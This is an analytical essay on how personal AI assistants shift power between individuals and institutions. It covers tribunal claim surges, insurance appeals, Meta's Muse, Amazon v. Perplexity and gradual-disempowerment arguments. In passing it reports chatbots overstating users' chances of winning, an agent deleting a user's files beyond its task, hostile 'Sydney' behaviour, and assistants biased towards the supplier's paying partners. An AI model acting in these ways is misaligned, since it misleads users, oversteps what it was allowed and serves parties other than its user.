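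The Fair Work Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said the "only reasonable inference" was that AI is the main cause of the rise in claims, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The evidence for this is good but indirect. About 40% of surveyed applicants said they had used generative AI, and Commission members identified it in 50% to 75% of cases, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). Figures from the Federal Court are a reason for caution. The court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented people to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, but its figures don't link the rise to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

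Research for the Commission identified several ways AI increases the number of claims. Filing takes less effort, so fewer people give up. Chatbots also direct people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a "general protections" claim, which has broader rules, and often overstate their users' chances of success. One employer reported a nearly tenfold increase in contested dismissals since early 2024, but that is a single company's account.

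Fees are less effective at controlling the number of claims when chatbots overstate users' chances of winning. Suppose a claim costs A$400 in time and fees without AI and A$120 with it, including the Commission's fee of A$89.70. For a woman with a 60% chance of winning A$5,000, the claim is worth A$3,000 on average. For a man with a 5% chance, it is worth A$250, so he should file only if he has AI. Raising the fee until filing with AI costs A$400 should deter him. But if he believes a chatbot's estimate of 30%, he thinks his claim is worth A$1,500 and still files. The woman, who has just lost her wages, may be unable to afford the higher fee.

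The Commission chose to require more human effort. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document has had to disclose this and explain how, though disclosure alone doesn't count against them. They must also check every detail themselves, since one AI tool can't verify another's work. If they don't, the Commission can give the document less weight, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026).

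These rules apply to employers too, but a large employer can spread the cost of checking over hundreds of cases, while a dismissed worker has only one. Still, checking should help her notice a bad argument before she relies on it, and the Commission has published advice and suggested prompts.

The government also introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let the Commission require a person to get permission before filing further claims of a specified kind, once it has dismissed one of their claims as frivolous, vexatious or hopeless. According to *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026), the bill would also remove a slow preliminary hearing held when an employer denies having dismissed the worker. This second change would help genuine claimants, because their cases could go straight to conciliation.

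The Commission is also speeding up its own work. In a trial, staff try to contact both sides within 14 days and settle suitable disputes informally. The Commission is also considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. So far, it has made careless claims riskier to bring and some disputes easier to resolve. These figures don't show whether workers with AI win more often or receive more money.

### Patients and health insurers

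Insurers were using algorithms in coverage decisions before most patients had AI help with appeals. In 2023 the families of two patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used an algorithm to cut off older people's care. UnitedHealth denied this. Claimable, which launched in 2024, uses AI to write appeals for about $50 each. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes a free alternative from the non-profit Counterforce Health, which also sends copies of appeals to state regulators to help them spot patterns in refusals.

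These services exist because few people appeal, although appeals often work. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI prior authorization appeals templates*, Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans within Medicare, refused advance approval for treatment 4.1 million times in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. Of the appeals, 80.7%, or about 380,000, succeeded at least partly.

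Claimable's co-founder, Warris Bokhari, has put its success rate at 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, and more recently at 80%, according to TIME (2026). Neither figure exceeds the 80.7% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in general, though the two groups of patients differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that Claimable's letters are no better than others. The main benefit of such services may be that people who would have given up now appeal.

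An invented example shows what this could do to an insurer. It refuses 1,000 treatments that cost $2,000 each.

| | Few patients appeal | Half of patients appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 115 | 500 |
| Share that succeed | 81% | 60% |
| Patients who get treatment | 93 | 300 |
| Insurer avoids paying | $1.81 million | $1.40 million |

The success rate falls because the additional appeals are weaker or because the insurer argues against them better. Even so, three times as many patients get treatment. The insurer still saves most of the money, since half of the patients never appeal.

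In WABE's report, the law professor Jennifer Oliva warns of an "AI arms race" in which insurers step up their own use of AI as patients become better at appealing. Her prediction is uncertain, and the success rates that companies publish can't test it. Nor can reports of quick results, such as one about a clinic coordinator who began to receive approvals within a day after switching to Counterforce. A test would need to follow similar refusals over several years and record who used AI, how each insurer replied and who eventually got treatment.

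Insurers are also less free than a magazine to change the procedure. IntuitionLabs notes that CMS requires a qualified clinician to review Medicare Advantage decisions on whether treatment is medically necessary. If a patient's appeal costs $2 and the clinician's time costs $100, more appeals raise the insurer's costs even when they fail. The insurer can save money by approving treatments it would probably have to approve on appeal anyway.

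Appeal services may also give patients some of the advantages of a repeat player. A service that handles thousands of cases can learn which arguments persuade which insurer, which a single patient cannot do. Claimable has negotiated with drugmakers and hospital systems about using its service to appeal on patients' behalf. These organisations have a lasting interest in the outcome, so they might pay to fight for a better rule when a patient would accept the treatment and end the dispute.

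### Job applications

Employers sorted applications with software long before applicants had chatbots. A well-written application could still help, partly because it took effort to write. In an experiment run before ChatGPT, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton offered randomly chosen jobseekers on an online labour market software that improved the writing in their résumés. Employers hired those jobseekers 8% more often than jobseekers who weren't offered it.

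Applicants can benefit from AI help that their competitors lack. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied what happened on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term work, once everyone could use language models. Employers there had been willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but they no longer were after the models arrived.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do a job well. Before AI, 12 of these 20 write a tailored letter, and so do 8 of the other 80. An employer who interviews only people with tailored letters finds that 60% of them are suitable. Once AI writes a tailored letter for everybody, the same rule selects all 100 applicants, only 20% of whom are suitable, so the employer has good reason to stop reading the letters.

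Galdin and Silbert estimated the effects by modelling a market where written applications contain no information about ability. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Easier writing therefore helped some applicants and hurt others. Applicants as a group gained no power over employers, who also became worse at finding good workers.

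An employer in this position may rely more on interviews, tests or personal recommendations. Recommendations favour people with connections, and tests take time that applicants with jobs or children may not have. AI interviews would let employers ask many more applicants for that time, since no member of staff would need to be in the room. Neither study tested employers that screen with AI, so it is unclear how applicants and employers would fare once both use it.

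### Who has to do the answering

The pattern fits job applications and *Clarkesworld* best, because an employer or a magazine can ignore what it receives. It fits courts and insurers less well, because they must respond by law. Federal courts can't refuse cases in bulk, and only Congress can add judges. When the law also requires a human to do the work, cheap AI gives individuals an advantage that the institution can't easily remove.

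Shah and Levy worry that cases against government agencies could pile up, because a person can now sue an agency at little cost but the agency's cost of responding hasn't fallen. They say the largest increases in self-representation are in civil rights, immigration and benefit appeals, many of which are against the federal government. Cohen-Sasson's results support this worry less outside civil rights, since the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration cases and by 2.3 points in Social Security cases. Agencies could also start drafting their replies with AI.

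Shah and Levy suggest increasing courts' capacity by relaxing the guidance that prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. They also propose a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. This could spare people with good claims a long wait behind weak ones. But people without lawyers would be most likely to use such a court, so errors by its AI would mainly harm them, and they would need a cheap way to reach a human judge.

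*Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) proposes giving individuals' agents a technical means to connect with institutions' AI systems, question their decisions and contest them. The proposal addresses decisions whose reasons people can't see, such as an employer's rejection of an application or a bank's refusal of a loan. A patient whose insurer sends a refusal letter at least knows what to appeal against, whereas a rejected applicant often has no reasons to respond to. The connection would be of little use unless the institution also had to give reasons and reconsider. If it did, an employer might face thousands of automated challenges for every vacancy, and would probably ask for limits like those the Fair Work Commission has introduced.

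## Whose interests a personal assistant serves, and who can shut it out

An agent that challenges a refused loan or a rejected job application helps its user only if it works for her and the institution will deal with it. The contests and bargaining experiments assumed both conditions. But most people will get their assistants from large companies with interests of their own, and other large companies may refuse to deal with those assistants.

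### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, classify agents by whom they serve. A platform agent is designed to further the interests of the company that controls it, which runs or hopes to run a digital platform. An agent advocate represents only its user and has no obligations to any platform. Ideally it runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does and control the data it collects. Most real products will fall somewhere between the two.

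Unlike a lawyer, who represents one client, Amazon stands between buyers and sellers, takes a cut from their trades and decides much of what each can see of the other. People can still get round a platform, for example by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb owner or by researching a product elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to do this less once an agent does their searching. The agent would also have far more detailed information about each of them than current advertising systems, which rely on statistical patterns across billions of people and have only a slight effect on most individuals.

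Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will dominate unless someone intervenes. Platform companies already have users, data on how people carry out tasks, and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. They can also buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Replacing them with newer companies might not help, because several AI companies want to become platforms.

People may still prefer a platform agent because it is more convenient and more secure. Running your own agent has risks. Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents have these advantages, but want to move as far towards advocates as safety allows.

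### How a supplier can influence an assistant

Meta's Muse shows how a supplier's income can conflict with its users' interests. Besides selling subscriptions, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October 2026, and that they used it most often for shopping.

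In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) objects that an assistant can't be loyal to both sides of a sale. He prefers to buy flights directly from the airline, but the travel company Expedia has signed up with Muse and pays Meta, so he expects the assistant's loyalty to "follow the coin".

Suppose a woman's headphones stop working and she asks her assistant to sort it out. Partner shops pay the assistant's supplier 3% of each sale.

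| What the assistant does | Cost to her | Fee to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the old pair replaced under warranty | $0 | $0 |
| Buys a new pair from a shop that pays no fee | $150 | $0 |
| Buys the same new pair from a partner shop | $160 | $4.80 |
| Buys a more expensive pair from a partner shop | $250 | $7.50 |

She would do best with the warranty claim, which earns the supplier nothing. If every shop paid the same 3%, the supplier would have no reason to prefer one shop over another, but it would still earn more when she spent more.

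The tasks that best protect people from companies often involve no sale. Azhar reports that one user asked Muse to claim compensation for a delayed Delta flight and had $250 of credit five minutes later. Such successes may attract new users, but the supplier has a more direct financial reason to improve how the assistant shops than how it handles complaints.

Fees can also raise prices. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, Heer (2026) calls the planned commission another layer of rent-seeking. If shops recover it by charging everyone more, people who never use Muse will help pay for it.

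A supplier can influence an assistant without charging for each sale. It could sell places near the top of the options the assistant presents, as search engines do. Muse carries no adverts, but it makes unprompted suggestions, and a paid one could look just like the others. Defaults matter too, because people often accept the shop or payment method an assistant picks. Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, which covers some damaged or lost goods. The supplier chooses a default like this, even if it is good for the user.

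An assistant also learns things that would help the other side in a negotiation. A tenant might tell hers that she would pay up to $1,500 for a flat, which a landlord would like to know. The more the assistant learns about her, the harder it is for her to switch to another. If she would need 20 hours to teach a new assistant the same things, and values her time at $20 an hour, switching would take $400 worth of her time. Her supplier could therefore make her up to $400 worse off, through higher prices or worse service, before switching was worthwhile.

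Competition limits how far a supplier can bias its assistant. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and that he expects Muse to earn more. If a user is worth $300 a year, sending her to the partner shop for a $4.80 fee is profitable only if fewer than about one in 60 such users leave for a year as a result. This discourages bias that people can notice. But in Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse prices, so users could easily miss a $10 difference on a pair of headphones.

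### What Meta's safeguards cover

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a product with unusually strong protection against hackers and mistakes. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud. A separate system called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. It asks before it buys anything or sends an email, and it keeps a complete record of its actions.

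Users also choose which services Muse can connect to, and whether it can only read their email or also send messages. Meta can use their queries unless they opt out. Meta has promised a confidential version before the end of 2026 that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds.

These measures do much less to prevent favouritism. When Muse asks for approval, the user sees the headphones it proposes to buy but may not see the cheaper pair it passed over. Meta's executives also acknowledge that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Even in the confidential version, Meta would write the software that runs on the virtual machine, and an assistant could keep all of a user's data private while recommending shops that pay its supplier.

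A month before Muse launched, Brandtzaeg (2026) criticised Zuckerberg's essay on similar grounds in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*. He argues that equal access to an assistant does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the infrastructure decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He says personal assistants can create an "illusion of decentralization".

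Meta promises that each person stays in control of their Muse. That is largely true of permissions, since the user decides what Muse can read and when it can act. But Meta controls the fees, the free allowance and the model itself. The user is like someone who can choose which flats to visit but doesn't know who pays her broker.

Brandtzaeg also points out that a jury found Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. The case concerned Meta's older products, but the verdict is a reason to give less weight to promises that users can't check.

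This argument about incentives doesn't show that Muse favours anyone. The studies that Kapoor and colleagues cite are about older platforms, which favoured their own products and those of advertisers. Researchers could test Muse directly by giving it 1,000 requests for items that both a partner shop and a non-partner shop sell, with each kind of shop cheaper in half the cases. If Muse picked the more expensive shop 12% of the time when that shop was a partner and 4% of the time when it wasn't, the difference of eight percentage points would measure favouritism. Muse asks for approval before it buys, so the researchers could stop each test at that point without buying anything.

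### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even an assistant that serves its user's interests is of little use on a website that blocks it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

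Amazon had already tried a milder method in August 2025, when it changed a file on its website that tells automated visitors where they may go, to turn away agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* explains that such files are advisory and cannot keep an agent out.

The lawsuit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It was unclear whose authorisation counted when a customer had agreed to the agent's visit and Amazon had not. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western United States, had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. According to Jones Day's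 *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule from that case is that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon until the case ended. The judge found that Amazon's refusal mattered even where customers had given permission. But the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, so Comet could keep shopping there during the appeal.

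On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes:

1. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages there.
2. The agent takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
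3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to click or type.
4. The customer's computer carries out the instructions on Amazon's website.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges read "access" as entering a computer system, and held that the law applies to people and companies. They wrote that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer accessed Amazon with the agent's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken either law. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go directly to Facebook's platform.

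The judges also worried that if using an agent without a website's approval were hacking, as Amazon claimed, ordinary customers might be committing a crime (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They found little merit in Amazon's argument that it would suffer lasting harm because the agent might not choose the best product or price, and they weren't convinced by its security concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

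On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, said the August ruling was correct both legally and technically.

### What the courts have not decided

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the two hacking laws, given the evidence so far. The case then went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed a revised complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New evidence about how Comet works could matter a great deal, because the ruling depended on the path Comet's messages take.

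The judges also left other legal claims open, including breach of contract, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If the customer is the one visiting Amazon, she is the one who breaks the contract when those terms forbid agents. The law professor Eric Goldman asks in his comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A company can also enforce its terms without suing. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

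The ruling may not protect Muse either. Comet works through the user's computer, but Muse has its own browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Cooley warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer face greater legal risk. Meta could argue that each virtual machine is the user's computer, since it serves one person and holds only that person's data. The Ninth Circuit did not consider that arrangement. An agent on the user's own device, which Kapoor and colleagues prefer for privacy and control, currently has the stronger legal position.

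### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant less than seven weeks after losing the appeal. It first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, and gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

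The Perplexity ruling didn't prevent Amazon from blocking AI agents. The judges had considered whether a company broke hacking laws by supplying an agent, and nobody had asked them to make Amazon serve one. American law generally lets a private business choose whom it deals with, unless a refusal breaks competition law or discriminates on a prohibited ground such as race.

Amazon's stated concerns are reasonable, since a faulty or hijacked agent could place orders the customer never wanted. But Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect, which came to $68.6 billion in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. Much of that comes from sellers who pay for a prominent place in search results, and they have little reason to pay if an agent does the searching.

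Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy for Me, has bought goods from other websites without asking the sites' owners. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. She found that Amazon had copied her product listings and was placing orders on behalf of its customers, some of whom then complained. Amazon thus expects other websites to accept its agent while it refuses Meta's.

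*Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that by late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block, and that the main issues were search results and advertising. A deal could set a precedent for how large retailers treat other companies' agents, according to *Meta’s Muse shopping bot could get Amazon access back* (The News International, 2026). Muse's users have no part in these talks. If Amazon allowed Muse back only on condition that it gave weight to sponsored products, advertisers would again influence what Muse's users bought, even though Muse itself would still contain no adverts.

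The more customers need a business, the more safely it can block their AI assistants. Suppose assistants handle a fifth of the sales at both a dominant online store and a small shop, and both block them. If nine in ten of the affected customers return to the dominant store and shop there themselves, it keeps 98% of its sales. If only one in ten returns to the small shop, it keeps 82%. The dominant store may earn more from showing adverts to the customers who return than it loses from the few who leave.

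Kapoor and colleagues considered that sellers might obstruct platform agents and so limit the power of the companies behind them. Amazon's block limits Meta's influence over shoppers, but it would work just as well against an agent completely loyal to its user.

### Duties of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees already have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry credentials certifying that they meet such a duty. A supplier that chose the partner shop because of its fee would then be breaking the law.

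This would be hard to prove, because the supplier could reply that the partner shop delivered faster or had better reviews, and for any single purchase that might be true. A simpler rule would ban suppliers from taking money from the other side of a sale, or make them pass it on to the user. In the headphones example, passing on the $4.80 fee would reduce the partner shop's price from $160 to $155.20, and the supplier would have no financial reason to favour that shop over the one that charged $150.

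Such a rule would also remove fees that could pay for free access. Muse users spend an average of more than $200 per purchase. At a 3% fee, someone who made one $200 purchase a month would bring in $72 a year, so the supplier would have to charge her about $6 a month to replace the fees. Many people could afford that, but those who couldn't might lose their assistant. A public subsidy of about the size needed for a baseline assistant would cover most of the cost. Without one, lawmakers would have to choose between keeping assistants affordable for everyone and requiring that only users pay for them.

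A legal duty also can't guarantee that a model will act in its user's interests. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers still don't know how to ensure that an agent reliably does what its principal wants. But the law could make suppliers pay for failures, which would give them a reason to test more carefully.

### Rights of access

Kapoor and colleagues propose that competition regulators stop platforms from blocking agents that use the same pages as people. Regulators might also require platforms to give authorised agents an API, a direct connection for software. The idea resembles net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms.

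Businesses would need some protection in return. Goldman points out that website owners need the power to stop attacks but will also claim more of it than they should. Under the proposal, an agent would carry a credential linking it to a person or company who could answer for its actions. Since 4 March 2026, Amazon's terms have required agents to identify themselves.

Identification can disadvantage users, because a shop that recognises an agent could show it a higher price, leave out discounts or respond slowly. A right of access would therefore need a rule that agents get the same offers as people. Sites could still limit how many requests agents make. For example, a booking site could allow each person one attempt at a scarce table, whether she made it herself or sent an agent.

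The case for a right to use an AI agent is weakest in ordinary shopping, where a customer can usually buy the same thing elsewhere. It is much stronger for dealings with insurers, banks and benefit offices. If an insurer barred agents from its online appeal form, patients would keep their legal right to appeal, but they would again have to fill in the form themselves, and some would give up.

Companies may also arrange access among themselves. Meta is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how customers' agents communicate securely with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption at first because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. People could switch to another company's assistant without losing access to shops if the protocol were open to all assistants on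 equal terms, but better terms for Meta's assistant, Muse, would give them another reason to stay with Meta.

### Moving to another assistant, or retraining the model

Data portability, the right to take your data to a competitor, would make switching assistants cheaper. If the woman who needed 20 hours to teach a new assistant could transfer her old one's notes in an hour, switching would cost her $20 instead of $400. Her supplier could then do her much less harm before it became worth her while to leave.

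The right would have to cover what the assistant has learned as well as what she told it. EU data protection law lets people take away much of the data they have provided, but generally not what a company has inferred from it. An assistant's most useful knowledge may be inferred, such as that she always regrets booking early flights. Transferred notes would also contain a lot of private information, so the new supplier would have to be at least as trustworthy as the old one.

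To deal with bias inside the model itself, Greenblatt suggests requiring AI developers, by law or by a strong norm, to let third parties align and fine-tune their models. Developers could provide the tools for this under outside inspection, or give the models' weights to secure organisations that would provide the tools instead. Many groups could then compete to offer versions of the best models that were more loyal to their users. A consumer association, for instance, could train a leading model on thousands of disputes to argue for the customer, and publish its tests.

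This would give people some of the benefits of open-weight models without making the weights public. The organisation hosting a model could still watch for dangerous uses and withdraw a harmful version. But it would have to decide which changes to allow, because training that makes a model more obedient to its user can also remove its refusals to help with crimes. Developers could also charge more than people could afford unless the rules prevented it. The proposal is far from current practice, since OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra.

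How much the proposal would help depends on where the bias comes from. If a supplier favours its partners through the shopping software it builds around a model, a competitor can avoid the bias by renting the same model and writing better software. Retraining is needed only if the developer has trained the favouritism into the model. Even then, the consumer association's version would need permission to use the websites where its users have accounts.

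## Uses of AI that reduce an institution's need for people

Even if everyone had a capable assistant that served only its user, and institutions had to deal with it, a fair bargain could still leave people with very little. Suppose a junior analyst's work is worth $80,000 a year to her firm, and she could earn $50,000 elsewhere. Splitting the $30,000 surplus evenly gives her a salary of $65,000. A new AI system then does the same work for $10,000, a price that *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) imagines for 2030. The firm will now pay her at most $10,000, and she won't work for that little, so there is no surplus left for her assistant to bargain over.

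In Emerson's terms, the firm has stopped depending on her. Governments might likewise come to need fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. They suspect that this need matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

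Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour make up about 60%. Cafés sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have wages to spend. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and businesses have less reason to make what wage earners want.

People could lose economic power even while they get richer. If an economy grew fourfold while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would still rise by a third. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

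The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the damage. AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might outlast the communities it harmed. The example given is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the data that developers use to train new models, and users could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text. The harm was small and people spread most of the stories, so this is weak evidence for the argument.

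Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work that explains public schooling and wider political rights partly by rulers' need for educated workers and willing soldiers. A government that could tax AI companies and automate its offices would have less reason to provide schooling or political rights.

Institutions can come to need fewer people without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a government may fear that its army will fall behind a more automated one. People's losses in one area can also make losses elsewhere harder to prevent. For example, a company that saves money by replacing its workers can spend some of it on lobbying against laws that would protect them.

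### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine compare a future in which AI can replace workers with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect this AI to cause an "intelligence curse".

One view is that powerful organisations look after people either because they bring in money or because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government funded by income tax recovers some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn, while one funded by oil needs only enough skilled people to get the oil to port.

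Government accounts can show whether this is starting to happen. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies and the firms that use AI began to supply shares like these, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign of the curse.

But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand live births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so the need for revenue can't explain the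 difference.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to stay in power. Drago and Laine doubt that the risk of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot most threats early and use cheap drones against an uprising. They also point out that oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries, and have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state with AI that could do every job.

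Political scientists still dispute whether oil itself harms democracy. Some argue that it does only where people already rely on patrons for their living. If they are right, countries with strong markets and independent employers would start from a safer position, although AI that replaced most workers would weaken that protection.

### The premises and the strongest objections

The argument that institutions will stop serving people rests on three premises:

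- AI will replace most human labour.
- Institutions look after people mainly because they need them.
- Votes and laws will not protect people once that need has gone.

The usual objection to the claim about labour is that people will still want some things from other people. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the government may lose its incentive to pay for schools even if demand for teachers survives. This reply works well for public services, but people with income from investments could still pay for human teachers, nurses and musicians themselves. If the economy grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of all income on human services, that spending would equal today's entire output, which is well above today's total wages.

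If some tasks always need people, that would protect workers' incomes better than their power. Their power depends on whether those tasks are essential, because a strike by power-station engineers can stop a country and a strike by musicians can't. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse if AI can eventually do everything. In another version of the model, some tasks always remain for people, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment by early 2026, but that is weak evidence about the effects of more capable AI.

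People can also have economic power without working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because some people will still own assets that produce a large income. This is a strong reply to the fear that AI systems will end up with all the money, but it is much less reassuring for people who live on wages, since the essay expects only a small fraction of people to own such assets. If a government seizes people's savings, those who can live only on investments are also more exposed than workers, who can still earn an income.

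A different problem for the premise about need is that generosity gets cheaper as societies get richer. Giving everyone an income equal to half of today's output per person would take 50% of today's economy but only 5% of one ten times as large. A mildly generous government could then provide what now requires strong political pressure. Drago and Laine accept that wealth and liberal ideas both helped make states treat people better, and that AI will increase wealth. They think the best outcome current incentives would allow is a rich society like Norway, where everyone has a high standard of living, but with almost no social mobility.

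In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the rich have always needed other people's labour and skill, and that once they no longer do, they will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He also thinks output could shrink, partly because people who expect AI to outcompete them may stop learning skills. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

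Norway is the best counterexample to the claim that votes and laws won't be enough. Its government put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people rank among the happiest in the world. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Retired people are a similar example on a smaller scale, since few employers need them but politicians court them because they vote.

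Drago and Laine reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's were when it found oil. More fundamentally, Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its people as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. But states have always needed people to count the votes and remove a government that refuses to leave, so no country has tested whether democracy can survive when the state needs hardly anyone.

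### Surveillance and enforcement with fewer people

States can use force, and they can watch a whole population because they can legally order phone companies and banks to hand over data. No personal AI assistant can match either power. AI could let states rely less on staff to exercise both.

Surveillance used to be limited mainly by how much officials could read. Suppose a government wants to check everything its 50 million citizens write and receive, at 10,000 words each a day. One official could cover about 12 people in an eight-hour shift, so the job would take more than four million officials. At list price, GPT-6.2 Sol could read the same text for less than 3 cents per person a day, or roughly $500 million a year in total. A reputable supplier would presumably refuse the work, but the government could run an open-weight model instead.

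The best-known current systems still use a lot of people. In Xinjiang, in western China, police have used software that pools data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and picks out individuals for officers to investigate. The authorities also recruited tens of thousands of extra police there, so the technology added to human staff rather than replacing them. In 2023, police in Iran began using cameras to identify women driving without headscarves and sending warnings by text message. This takes far fewer officers than stopping each car, but someone still has to impound the cars of drivers who ignore the warnings.

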